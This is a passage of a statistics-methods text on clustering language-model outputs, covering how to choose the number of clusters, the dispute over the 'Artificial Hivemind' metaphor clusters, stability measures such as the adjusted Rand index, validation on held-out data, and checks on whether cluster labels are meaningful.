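Hierarchical clustering starts with every item on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree. The researcher cuts the tree at some distance, and each remaining branch is a cluster. In the example with four outputs, 1 merges with 2 at distance 1, as does 8 with 9. If the distance between groups is measured between their closest members, the two pairs merge at distance 6, so any cut between 1 and 6 gives two clusters. With real outputs, merges often happen at almost every distance, so the number of clusters depends largely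 on where the researcher cuts the tree.

Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN define a cluster as a crowded region surrounded by emptier space. They can label isolated items as noise rather than assign them to a cluster. They don't need k in advance, but the researcher has to set a minimum cluster size. If this is 15, a type of answer that occurs only ten times can't form its own cluster, however distinctive it is.

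A mixture model treats the data as random draws from several probability distributions and counts each distribution as a cluster. To choose their number, researchers often minimise the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = p × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of items, and L is the probability (or probability density) of the data under the fitted model. Extra clusters improve the fit but add parameters. If a real group doesn't have the shape the model assumes, several distributions may fit it better than one, so there can be many more clusters than ideas.

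Spectral methods link each item to its nearest neighbours and look for parts of the resulting network with few links between them. They estimate the number of parts from a gap between eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the network. The gap is sometimes unclear, and its position can depend on how many neighbours each item is linked to.

Researchers can also ask a language model to read the outputs and group them by idea. A cluster is then a set of outputs that the model, following its instructions, labels as the same idea. This method doesn't rely on distances between embeddings, but it still doesn't settle how finely to divide the ideas. Readers might disagree, for example, about whether "time is a river" and "time is an ocean" are two ideas or a single comparison of time to water.

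### Choosing the number of groups

Zhang and colleagues trained models to keep their mathematical reasoning within about 4,000 tokens by rewarding short or confident answers. They calculated the entropy of the models' probabilities for each next token and clustered the resulting series. For Qwen3-8B trained with the confidence reward, the silhouette score was highest at two clusters, but the elbow in the inertia curve was at three.

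The silhouette score rises when groups are further apart, while the inertia only measures how close items are to their own centre. Zhang and colleagues kept both values of k and ran the rest of their analysis twice. They described each response by its average entropy within each group and measured how quickly the responses spread into new regions of the space of these averages during training. With either value, the spread accelerated around the time that accuracy collapsed, so this finding doesn't depend on choosing the right k.

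It also doesn't show that there are two or three natural kinds of series. The three groups had low, medium and high entropy, and k-means would also produce such groups from a continuous range. Zhang and colleagues describe the groups as a summary and do not assume that they are separate states with different meanings.

Ma and colleagues chose k differently. They grouped their 126 agents into five clusters, even though the average silhouette was higher with four (0.40) than with five (0.32) or six (0.29). With four clusters, k-means merged agents that locate the problem before editing any code with agents that alternate between editing and testing. Both kinds have short runs, but the researchers wanted to keep them apart. With six clusters, k-means split off a group of only three agents.

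Choosing categories this way is legitimate for a description, because the distinction could matter to someone who designs agents. The choice is weaker evidence that agents come in five types, since the researchers preferred five partly for its usefulness. Ma and colleagues report the scores for all three options and explain their choice. Their main results also don't use the clusters, so those results would be the same with any k. For example, they found that making fewer errors went with solving more problems in 47 combinations and with solving fewer in 48.

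### Two clusters of metaphors

The number of clusters was the main finding of *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a well-known study of whether language models all write alike. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. They embedded the 1,250 answers, used PCA to plot them in two dimensions, and reported that the answers "form just two primary clusters". The larger cluster centred on the metaphor "time is a river" and the smaller one on "time is a weaver".

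Jiang and colleagues presented this as an example of a broader convergence, which they called the Artificial Hivemind and described as a long-term risk to human creativity. The Decoder reported in *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* that "only two dominant clusters emerged", but the paper described one dominant cluster and one smaller one.

PCA only shows points from a certain angle and does not assign them to groups, so the two clusters described how the plot looked. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this description in several ways. They collected new answers from 15 mostly newer models, on time and 11 other topics, with 750 answers per topic. On their plot for time, they saw about six groups.

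They also calculated that the two plotted dimensions contained between 25 and 41 percent of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so most of the differences between answers were invisible in the plots. Reaching 90 percent took 60 to 110 dimensions.

Answers can form two distinct clusters even when the first two principal components contain a low share of the variance. Suppose that two equally large clusters have their centres two units apart, and that the answers in each cluster vary around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of 100 dimensions. The difference between the clusters contributes a variance of 1, and the variation within them contributes 100 × 0.2² = 4. The first two principal components then contain about 22 percent of the total variance, but the clusters are ten standard deviations apart and obvious on the plot. Schaeffer and colleagues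 claim only that the variance is less concentrated than it would be with two tight clusters.

A plot can also hide clusters, especially small ones. A group that makes up a share s of the answers, at distance d from all the others, adds s(1 − s)d² to the variance. This is 0.25d² for half of the answers but only 0.03d² for 3 percent of them. PCA keeps the directions with the highest variance, so it may leave out the direction that separates a rare kind of answer from the rest.

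### Counting the clusters again

Schaeffer and colleagues next applied three clustering methods to embeddings with 128 dimensions, and one of those methods also to embeddings with 256. Jiang and colleagues had shared 43 models' answers to the time prompt, so the test could be repeated on the original data. The table shows how many clusters each method produced. The last column uses samples of 750 original answers, to match the size of the new data.

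| Method | New data, 12 topics | New data, time only | Original data, 2,150 answers | Original data, samples of 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| Mixture model, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | – | 44 | – |
| Density-based (HDBSCAN) | 6–17 | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral | 4–23 | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

On the new data, the methods produced between 4 and 52 clusters, and none produced two for any topic at the main settings. But the counts vary too much for any of them to be a property of the language models. For the topic of time alone, the count ranges from 11 to 31 depending on the method. It also depends on the sample size. The mixture model found more than twice as many clusters in 2,150 of the original answers as in 750.

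The settings have just as large an effect. Raising HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 5 to 50 reduced the median number of clusters across the 12 topics from 32.5 to 4. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 11,760 combinations of topic and settings, and 11 percent of them, mostly those with a large minimum cluster size, gave two clusters or fewer.

The re-test on the original data supports the critics less than the new data does. In the samples of 750, the density-based and spectral methods found one to three clusters, and some coarser settings gave exactly two on the full set. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring clusters that merged because the original answers lie closer together. This is plausible, but it means the embeddings alone aren't enough to tell whether "two" was a bad description. The 43 models also differ from the 25 used for the original plot.

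### Reading the metaphors

The better test is to read what the answers compare time to. Schaeffer and colleagues had the language model Claude Fable 5 do this for both sets of answers, using only the text. Some answers contain several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Time is compared to | New data, 750 answers | Original data, 2,150 answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
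| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

In both sets, the river is the dominant metaphor, followed by a long tail of rare ones. The weaver ranks below second in both. This is good evidence against two main clusters, because no reasonable way of splitting or merging labels would close the gap between the river and everything else. Weavers may still have been more common among the 25 models in the original plot.

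Much of the tail comes from a few models. In the new data, 132 answers offered several metaphors, all from five of the 15 models. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 appeared only in these answers. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1 percent and the weaver's falls to 3.9 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the variety with the effective number of metaphors, exp(H), where H is the entropy over the different metaphors. It equals k when k metaphors are equally common. It is 6.23 for all 750 answers and 1.86 for those with a single metaphor. The second value reflects one very common metaphor and several rare ones, but without the individual shares it could be mistaken for evidence of two clusters.

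Jiang and colleagues were right that models return to the same metaphor, and if anything they understated how often this happens. They acknowledged in their paper that the division into rivers and weavers might oversimplify, and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variety in creative writing.

Time was also a favourable example because, of the 12 topics, it had the highest average similarity between answers from the same model. In a separate labelling of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68 percent of the answers about time and 23 percent of those about nature.

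### How similar is 0.8?

Jiang and colleagues based their case for a hivemind partly on the metaphors. They also ran 100 open-ended prompts and measured the cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt. For answers from the same model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

To interpret these numbers, we need a null distribution, the similarities we would expect if models had not converged on the same ideas. Jiang and colleagues used the similarities between answers to different prompts, which were 0.1 to 0.2. But answers to different prompts, such as an advertisement for a fictional religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen, can have almost nothing in common. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them.

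Schaeffer and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified such pairs by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts and taking pairs from different clusters, and separately by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15 prompts. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second, far above the 0.11 they found for different prompts.

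| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas according to the labels | 54% | 20% |

(The first row comes from an experiment with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety.)

Two answers with a similarity above 0.8 can therefore express entirely different ideas. But the original pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so part of the effect remains. The comparison is rough because the original pairs came from the same model, while the pairs with different ideas came from a pool of 43 models. Some of the gap may reflect each model's writing style.

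The surviving effect is evidence that models repeat ideas, but not that they repeat them more than people do. The stricter comparison leaves out every pair of answers that shares an idea, so any collection in which some ideas recur should exceed it. A hundred people writing metaphors about time would probably exceed it too, because some of them would also choose the river.

Average similarity also doesn't show how the ideas are distributed. Suppose that pairs of answers with the same idea have a similarity of 0.9 and pairs with different ideas have a similarity of 0.7. An average of 0.8 then means that half of all pairs share an idea. This would happen if two ideas each accounted for half of the answers. It would also happen, almost exactly, if 70 percent of the answers shared one idea and all the others were unique, since 0.7² = 0.49. These are the two disputed descriptions of the time metaphors.

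Another of Jiang and colleagues' measurements had no null distribution. For each prompt, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model had its own distinctive answers. If the 50 answers were a random draw, each model would be missing with a probability of about 0.125, so the expected count would be 25 × 0.875 = 21.9. Eight is between these extremes, and nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 writers as varied as people.

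The choice of measure also affected the debate about remedies. After min-p sampling failed to produce much variety, Jiang and colleagues argued that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the prompt instead. Telling the models they were a poet who avoids clichés more than tripled one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in, from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea did become less common, so the new prompt had some effect on content, but the embedding measure greatly overstates it.

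### The missing human baseline

Neither study compares the models with people, although the concern about creativity is that models are less varied than the people whose writing they might replace. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that often uses it could be reflecting what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers and did not use the data.

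*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study of 13 languages, compares model answers with human ones. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. The first figure has no human counterpart, because the study could not ask one person the same question repeatedly as if for the first time. The fairer comparison, between different models and different people, still shows a difference of about 0.09, but with only about three human authors.

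*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten language models with human-written stories from an online writing forum. People and three automatic methods assessed how similar the narratives were, and the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid made little difference. Since some of the assessments came from human readers, this result doesn't depend on the geometry of embeddings. Both studies support the broader claim that models vary less than people, and neither result requires knowing how many clusters there are.

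## Whether the same clusters come back

Schaeffer and colleagues found between 11 and 31 clusters of metaphors about time, depending on the clustering method. Choosing one method removes that variation, but the same method might still produce different groups the next time. This matters most for typology claims, which imply that the same groups would reappear.

### What changes between repetitions

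People use the word "stable" for clusters that have passed very different tests. The table lists the common tests, roughly from weakest evidence to strongest.

| What changes | What agreement would show |
|---|---|
| The random start of the algorithm | The groups are not an accident of one run of the software |
| A resample of the same trajectories | The groups do not depend on a few particular outputs |
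| Fresh runs of the same prompts | The groups describe how the model answers these prompts |
| New prompts | The groups describe how the model answers prompts of this kind |
| Another embedding or another labeller | The groups do not depend on one way of measuring similarity |

Fixing the random seed makes k-means return the same groups every time. This helps other people check the code, but it isn't evidence that a different seed would give the same groups.

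In the last row, the researcher changes how they measure similarity but collects the same outputs. Two embedding models could agree perfectly about groups that exist only for one set of twenty prompts. The best evidence therefore comes from changing both the prompts and the measurement.

### Comparing two groupings

The numbers that software gives to clusters are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in the next. The Rand index avoids this problem by looking at pairs of items. It is the share of pairs on which two groupings agree:

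Rand = (a + b) / N

Here a is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, b is the number that are apart in both, and N is the total number of pairs.

Suppose one run sorts six outputs into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another sorts them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Six outputs make 15 pairs. Four pairs are together in both groupings (1 with 2, and the three pairs among 4, 5 and 6), and six are apart in both (1 and 2, each with 4, 5 and 6). The groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67.

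This looks like decent agreement, but two completely unrelated groupings would also agree on many pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

Adjusted Rand = (Rand − E) / (1 − E)

E is the average Rand index we would get by shuffling the outputs at random between groups of the same sizes. In the example, one grouping puts 6 of the 15 pairs together and the other puts 7. After shuffling, an average of 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs would be together in both groupings, and 15 − 6 − 7 + 2.8 = 4.8 would be apart in both. So E is 7.6/15, or 0.51, and the adjusted Rand index is only 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average.

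The two groupings differ only in where they put output 3. In a sample this small, moving that one output lowers the score from 1 to 0.32.

### Whether each cluster comes back

A high score for the whole grouping can hide the loss of a small cluster. Suppose 100 outputs form clusters of 60, 35 and 5, and the five join the cluster of 35 when the researcher repeats the analysis. The adjusted Rand index is still 0.93. If the five were the harmful outputs, the repeat analysis no longer shows the most important finding.

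The statistician Christian Hennig published a method in 2007 that scores each cluster separately. The researcher resamples the data many times and clusters each resample. For each original cluster, they look for the most similar new one, counting only the outputs that are in the resample. The measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of outputs in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them:

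J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A cluster's stability is its average score over all resamples. In the example, the cluster of 60 scores 1 and the cluster of 35 scores 35/40, or 0.875. The cluster of five scores only 5/40, or 0.125, which makes its loss obvious.

A common rule of thumb is that clusters averaging at least 0.75 are stable and those averaging below 0.6 should not be trusted. Very large clusters can meet these thresholds too easily. A cluster that contains 90 of 100 outputs would score 0.9 even if the new analysis put all 100 in a single group.

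In *Clustering strategy and method selection*, Hennig (2015) bases the decisions in a cluster analysis on its purpose. An unstable cluster of five outputs is acceptable to someone who wants to know a model's usual kinds of answer, but not to someone looking for rare failures.

### Resampling the same outputs

Collecting new outputs costs money, so researchers often test stability by clustering random subsamples of the outputs they already have. In *Clustering stability*, an overview of the theory, von Luxburg (2010) explains that a subsample that is too small may no longer contain the structure, while one almost as large as the original sample will give nearly the same groups whatever the data look like. Von Luxburg calls the second problem trivial stability.

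We can estimate the size of this effect for k-means, because its cluster centres are averages. Suppose a centre is the average of n outputs that have standard deviation σ. If the researcher keeps a random 80 percent of them, the new average typically differs from the old one by

σ × √(1/(0.8n) − 1/n) = 0.5σ/√n

The averages of two independent samples of n outputs typically differ by 1.41σ/√n, but the average of an 80 percent subsample typically differs from that of the full sample by only 0.5σ/√n. Comparing the subsample with the full sample therefore makes the cluster centres look almost three times as steady as they would with fresh data. The same bias affected Sarkar's rule for when to stop running a prompt. Comparing two 80 percent subsamples with each other reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because they share most of their outputs. Their averages typically differ by 0.71σ/√n.

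Resampling still helps identify which outputs are hard to place. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) describes a consensus matrix, which records how often each pair of items lands in the same cluster across many subsamples. A value near 1 or 0 means the method consistently joins or separates the pair. If many pairs have values around 0.5, the boundaries between the clusters are doubtful, and the matrix shows which items are involved.

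### When a language model does the sorting

Language models that sort texts by meaning also have a random element, and two recent studies tested how much their groupings vary. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how many different techniques a model uses when it solves the same mathematical problem several times. They had the model GPT-OSS-120B summarise each proof and then sort the summaries by technique.

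To check the sorting, they drew up to five random subsets of the proofs for each problem, had the model sort each subset from scratch, and compared the result with the original grouping of the same proofs. The average Rand index was 87.8 percent for proofs by humans and 88.6 percent for a mixture of human and model proofs. Sorting the full texts instead of summaries gave 82.3 and 79.4 percent, and sorting lists of keywords gave 79.1 and 80.0 percent.

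*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves the prompts of a team of AI agents. After each failure, a language model writes a suggestion for changing an agent's prompt, and a model then groups the suggestions that call for similar changes. Chu and colleagues repeated the grouping five times on the same suggestions. The adjusted Rand index was 0.515 for failures on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, and 0.412 for failures on PUPA, a privacy benchmark.

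The figures for proofs are not adjusted for chance, and the agreement expected by chance depends on the sizes of the groups, so these figures don't show that language models sort proofs much more reliably than feedback. The next table shows what an average Rand index of 0.88 would mean for twenty proofs if both groupings had the sizes in the left column.

| Group sizes | Rand index by chance | Adjusted Rand index |
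|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 10 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Five groups of 4 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| One group of 19 and a single proof | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The adjusted scores for feedback fall within this range, so the proofs could be more or less stable than the feedback. For the same reason, we can't be sure that summaries work better than keywords. If keywords led the model to form groups of different sizes, some of the gap between 80 and 88 percent could come from chance agreement.

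Chu and colleagues gave the model identical input each time, so only its randomness could change the groups. Petrov and colleagues also changed which proofs the model was given together, which is a harder test. A model might separate two proofs by induction when given only those two, but group them together when the other proofs use geometry.

Petrov and colleagues note that a useless grouping could pass their test, because a model that always put every proof into a single group would have a Rand index of 100 percent. To rule this out, they inspected the groups by hand and found them mathematically sensible.

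The results for feedback are clearly better than chance, as Chu and colleagues say. But they come from one of the easiest tests of reproducibility, and they are too low to support a typology of failures. Someone who published the groups from one run as the ways agents fail might have published a rather different list after another run.

The groups can still be good enough to improve prompts. On HotpotQA, the agents' final score was 73.9 with feedback grouped by meaning and 71.6 with random groups, with standard errors of about one point. On PUPA, the scores were 95.2 and 94.8. Replacing the language model's groups with groups based on embeddings also made little difference on most of the benchmarks. Chu and colleagues need groups that lead to better prompts, and different groupings may do that equally well.

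### Stable groups in continuous data

Clusters can be highly reproducible even when the data have no gaps. Suppose a model's outputs differ only in length, and their lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 100 sentences. If k-means divides n of these outputs into two clusters, "short" and "long", the boundary lies near 50 sentences and varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 28.9/√n.

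For two fresh samples of 100 outputs, the boundaries would be about three sentences apart on average, so the two groupings would disagree about only 3 percent of outputs. This gives an adjusted Rand index of about 0.88, which rises to about 0.96 with 1,000 outputs per sample. So a score can look excellent even when "short" and "long" outputs are not separate kinds. Overlap between the samples also raises the score. If the researcher compared 80 percent subsamples with the full set of 100 outputs, it would be about 0.95 instead of 0.88.

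Something similar seems to have happened in a study of human learners. In *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery*, Lyu, Li and Yang (2026) used k-means to sort 4,986 users of an online tutoring system into five groups, based on nine features such as how often they watched videos or revised their answers. When Lyu and colleagues clustered 80 percent subsamples, the results matched the original groups with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.984.

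But the average silhouette was only 0.333, which indicates modest separation. The largest group, with 65 percent of users, contained people who were close to average on everything. Lyu and colleagues split this group into four milder styles, with a silhouette of 0.199 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.915. The density-based method HDBSCAN found no clusters and labelled every user as noise.

A score of 0.984 does not by itself show that the groups are separate. In the example of output lengths, dividing an even spread into two groups would score about 0.99, given 5,000 outputs and the same kind of subsampling. Lyu and colleagues also used only three subsamples, although the lowest score was still 0.965. They treat the styles as a reproducible description of how people study rather than as tightly separated groups, which fairly reflects the evidence.

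In the same study, Lyu and colleagues also clustered the users using only the first half of each person's answers. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the original ones was 0.253, even though the original data included those answers. The groups changed much more than they did when a fifth of the users were removed. People may have changed how they studied, or half of the record may be too little to measure their habits.

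Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, also found that clusters of test questions were stable but weakly separated. They trained embeddings of questions to predict which of 112 language models would answer each one correctly, then clustered the questions with k-means. They tried between 37 and 87 clusters and ten random starts. The results hardly varied between starts, but the silhouette scores were low throughout. They conclude that the models' abilities overlap and don't divide into separate subjects.

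Their check is less demanding than it sounds, because it compared summary scores, such as how well the clusters matched school subjects. Two clusterings can match school subjects equally well even if they group different questions together. An adjusted Rand index between the clusterings would have shown whether the same questions stayed together.

### What stability can rule out

The problem with continuous data is an example of a more general result. Theorists define the instability of a method as

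Instab(k, n) = E[ d(C, C′) ]

where C and C′ are the groupings that the method produces from two independent samples of n items, with k clusters each. The distance d is the share of items whose group differs, after matching up the cluster labels as well as possible.

In 2006, Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál studied a version of k-means that always finds the grouping with the lowest inertia. They proved that instability shrinks to zero as the samples grow if a single grouping is best for the whole population. This holds for every k that has a single best grouping, whether or not the data contain k clusters. Instability remains only if several groupings tie for best, which usually requires some symmetry in the data.

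For example, suppose the data contain three clusters, two of which are close together. With k = 2, the method will always merge those two, so the result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. If there are four clusters at the corners of a square, k = 2 will sometimes split them into left and right and sometimes into top and bottom. This result is unstable, although the clusters are very clear. Von Luxburg calls the theorem's interpretation "distressing" because stability depends on symmetry and not on whether k is correct.

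In practice, k-means doesn't always find the best grouping, and this makes stability more informative. If the data consist of two well-separated, bell-shaped groups and the researcher asks for three clusters, k-means has to split one of the groups. It splits each about half the time, depending on the random start. If the researcher asks for two, it reliably finds the two groups. The proof covers only this case, with a suitable method for choosing the starting centres, but von Luxburg expects that, more generally, too many clusters lead to instability, the right number leads to stability, and too few can lead to either.

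This more optimistic picture still assumes that separate groups exist and that k-means can represent them. It also applies only to small numbers of clusters, around ten rather than a hundred. Running k-means from several starts and keeping the best result is generally sensible, but it brings the method closer to the idealised version, whose results can look stable even when k is wrong.

Researchers can compare the stability of their clusters with the stability they get on artificial data that has no clusters, made for example by shuffling the values of each feature separately. This comparison also corrects for instability that tends to rise with the number of clusters even in data without any structure. Von Luxburg recommends the correction in principle, but reports that it often had no effect in practice and that nobody had thoroughly compared its different versions.

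Stability is still worth testing. Von Luxburg writes that nobody should consider completely unstable solutions. If the groups change whenever the algorithm starts from a different point, any names the researcher gives them describe a single run of the software. A reproducible typology must be stable, but a stable one may still consist of convenient divisions of a continuous range. Such divisions can be useful, as when doctors divide blood pressure into normal and high without believing that there is a gap between the two. A researcher who has shown only stability can claim that a procedure sorts a model's outputs consistently, but not that the outputs come in separate kinds.

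### Checking clusters on new data

Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, describe how to test clusters on data that was not used to find them. The researcher uses one set of data, the discovery data, to make every choice, including the method and the number of clusters, and only then looks at a second set, the validation data. The validation data should ideally be newly collected. If that isn't possible, they usually recommend setting aside half of the original sample before the analysis begins.

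Researchers can use the validation data in two ways. In method-based validation, they apply the same procedure to it and check whether the new clusters resemble the old ones. If the discovery data had one cluster with 80 percent of the outputs and another with 20 percent, the validation data should have a similar split. In result-based validation, they keep the old clusters, assign each new output to one of them, and check whether the old findings still hold, for example whether one cluster still contains most of the failed runs.

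Combining the two gives a test of cluster membership. With k-means, it works as follows:

1. Cluster the discovery data and record the centre of each cluster.
2. Assign each validation output to the nearest of these centres.
3. Cluster the validation data separately, with the same settings.
4. Calculate the adjusted Rand index between the assignments from steps 2 and 3.

Other clustering methods need a different rule for step 2, often a classifier trained on the discovery clusters. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* gives an example in which a classifier learned the clusters from 70 percent of the data and predicted them for the rest. On one data set, the predictions closely matched the clusters found in the held-out part. On another, PANCAN, the match was weaker because the classifier and the new clustering placed two of the clusters differently. The classifier can also cause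 a poor score, so Ullmann and colleagues recommend one that assigns items the same way the clustering method does.

Many researchers split their data repeatedly and choose the number of clusters that is most stable across the splits. This is reasonable, but it uses every output to make the choice and leaves none for an independent check. Ullmann and colleagues therefore advise keeping a validation set out of the repeated splitting. They warn that a clustering chosen for its stability on the discovery data may still fail on the validation data.

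With language models, the result also depends on whether the researcher splits the sample by output or by prompt. Suppose a sample contains five runs of each of twenty prompts. If the researcher divides the 100 outputs at random, about 19 of the twenty prompts will have runs in both halves. Agreement between the halves shows that the clusters reappear in fresh runs of the same prompts, but hardly tests whether they reappear with new prompts. To test that, the researcher has to put all the runs of a prompt in the same half. This leaves only ten prompts in each half, so writing new prompts for the validation set is better if the budget allows.

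The right validation data also depend on the claim. Ullmann and colleagues distinguish between inferential clustering, where the items are a sample from a larger population, and descriptive clustering, where the researcher cares about those particular items. Ma and colleagues found five clusters among 126 software agents, which could be read either way. If the claim is about how those 126 agents differ, the validation data should be the same agents' attempts at new problems. The researcher can then compare the two groupings directly, without a classifier, and see which agents changed groups. To support the claim that software agents in general come in these five types, the validation data have to include agents outside the original 126.

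## Whether the clusters mean what their labels say

A clustering method only sorts a model's outputs into numbered groups. A person or a language model then reads a few members of each group and gives it a label, such as "cautious answers" or "solves by elimination". The label is a new claim about what the members have in common, and the fact that the method produces the same groups every time is not evidence that the claim is true.

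### Why almost any group can get a name

People can usually find something in common between a few texts, even ones picked at random. Miller and Alexander warn about this tendency to see patterns in noise in *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024). They therefore included random groups for comparison when they asked 39 reviewers to name clusters of Twitter biographies. Reviewers saw each group's ten most frequent words and 20 of its biographies, and could write "None" if no name fitted.

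All the biographies came from people who had recently mentioned Donald Trump, so "People interested in US politics" would have been a fair label for any of the groups, including the random ones. Language models can easily produce labels like this because they usually label one cluster at a time. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) points out that nothing in that process prevents duplicate labels or labels too vague to identify a cluster.

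To judge a label, we need to know how often it fits outputs outside the cluster. Suppose "checks its own work" describes 18 of the 20 outputs in a cluster. The label is informative if it describes only 10 of the other 80 outputs. If it describes 72 of them, it fits 90 percent of outputs both inside and outside the cluster, so it doesn't distinguish the cluster from the rest.

A simple safeguard is blind labelling, in which several reviewers name each group independently, without knowing what the researcher expects or which groups are random. Miller and Alexander score a cluster by the share of reviewers who used the most common word in its names. If 26 of 39 reviewers included "conservative", the score would be 0.67. But reviewers could agree on "politics" for every cluster, so they also measure how much each cluster's vocabulary differs from that of the cluster most similar to it.

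### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced another test, which doesn't need a label. It was designed for topic models, which find groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. People see five words from a topic and one intruder, a word that is rare in that topic but common in another. Most people can spot "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, but with car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire they can only guess, and about one in six will be right. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

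In one topic about politics, seven of the eight people chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words. The type of topic model that was usually best at predicting the words in new documents produced the topics that made the least sense to people, so a good statistical fit did not guarantee meaningful groups.

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers largely replaced them with automatic coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's words occur near each other in a large collection of text. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that introduced newer topic models. All of them claimed more coherent topics, but none had systematically asked people to judge them. When Hoyle and colleagues compared three models themselves, one clearly had the highest automatic score. People did better at the intruder test with that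 model's topics but rated another model's topics higher. Even for the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the differences detected between sets of topics did not appear in human judgements.

In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) found an even larger mismatch in articles on the philosophy of science. Of six methods, Top2Vec had the highest coherence scores, but philosophy students found the intruder in its topics only 69 percent of the time, the lowest rate. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest rate, 90 percent.

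A real group can also fail the intruder test. One topic in the 2021 study contained words such as "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", which belong together in the property listings of the *New York Times*, but only 23 percent of people found the intruder. Similarly, judges who don't know what task a model was given may not see what a cluster of its outputs has in common.

The result also depends on how the researcher picks the intruder. In the philosophy study, people were slightly less accurate when the intruder was closer in meaning to the other words. For clusters of trajectories, it makes sense to take the intruder from the nearest other cluster, since a very different intruder would make even a poor cluster look coherent.

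*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) applied the test to features inside a language model, found by a tool that breaks hidden states into simpler components. Each trial showed four texts that activated a feature and one that did not. Across 56 features, Paulo and Belrose, who acted as the human judges, picked out the odd text 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

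A handful of trials isn't enough to judge a single feature or cluster. A judge who guesses among five texts will get at least three out of five trials right about 6 percent of the time. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of molecular structure, used 24 to 54 trials per feature and counted a feature as interpretable if the judge was right at least half the time. Even with 24 trials, the chance of doing that well by guessing is less than 0.1 percent.

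### Random groups of the same size

In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) made one of the most thorough attempts to show that clusters mean what their labels say. They gave 3,800 problems from five collections to eight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After a model solved a problem, they fed the problem and solution back through it and recorded how active each internal component was during the reasoning. They also multiplied this activity by a measure of how sensitive the text's probability was to the component's weights.

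They then ran k-means on each of the 40 combinations of model and collection, using the silhouette score to pick a number of clusters from 5 to 12. This produced 225 clusters in total.

As a first check, they compared each clustering with 200 random groupings of the same solutions. The random groups had the same sizes as the real ones, so that an advantage could not come from the number of clusters or from one cluster being very large. The average silhouette of the real clusters was only 0.204, but they beat all 200 random groupings in all 40 cases. The p-value was therefore the smallest that the test allows:

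(1 + 0) / (1 + 200) ≈ 0.005

Scoring better than a random grouping is weak evidence that the clusters are real. K-means puts nearby points together by design, while a random grouping ignores where the points are, so k-means would score better on almost any data, even the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The test mainly shows that k-means grouped nearby points, although Goudarzi and colleagues write that it establishes that the clusters are real. A harder test would compare these clusters with the ones k-means produces from artificial data without groups.

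Their own results show that the test can do little to distinguish one clustering from another. When they clustered the written text of the same solutions, they got very different groups, based mostly on topic, and those groups also passed in all 40 cases.

### Checking the judge with control bundles

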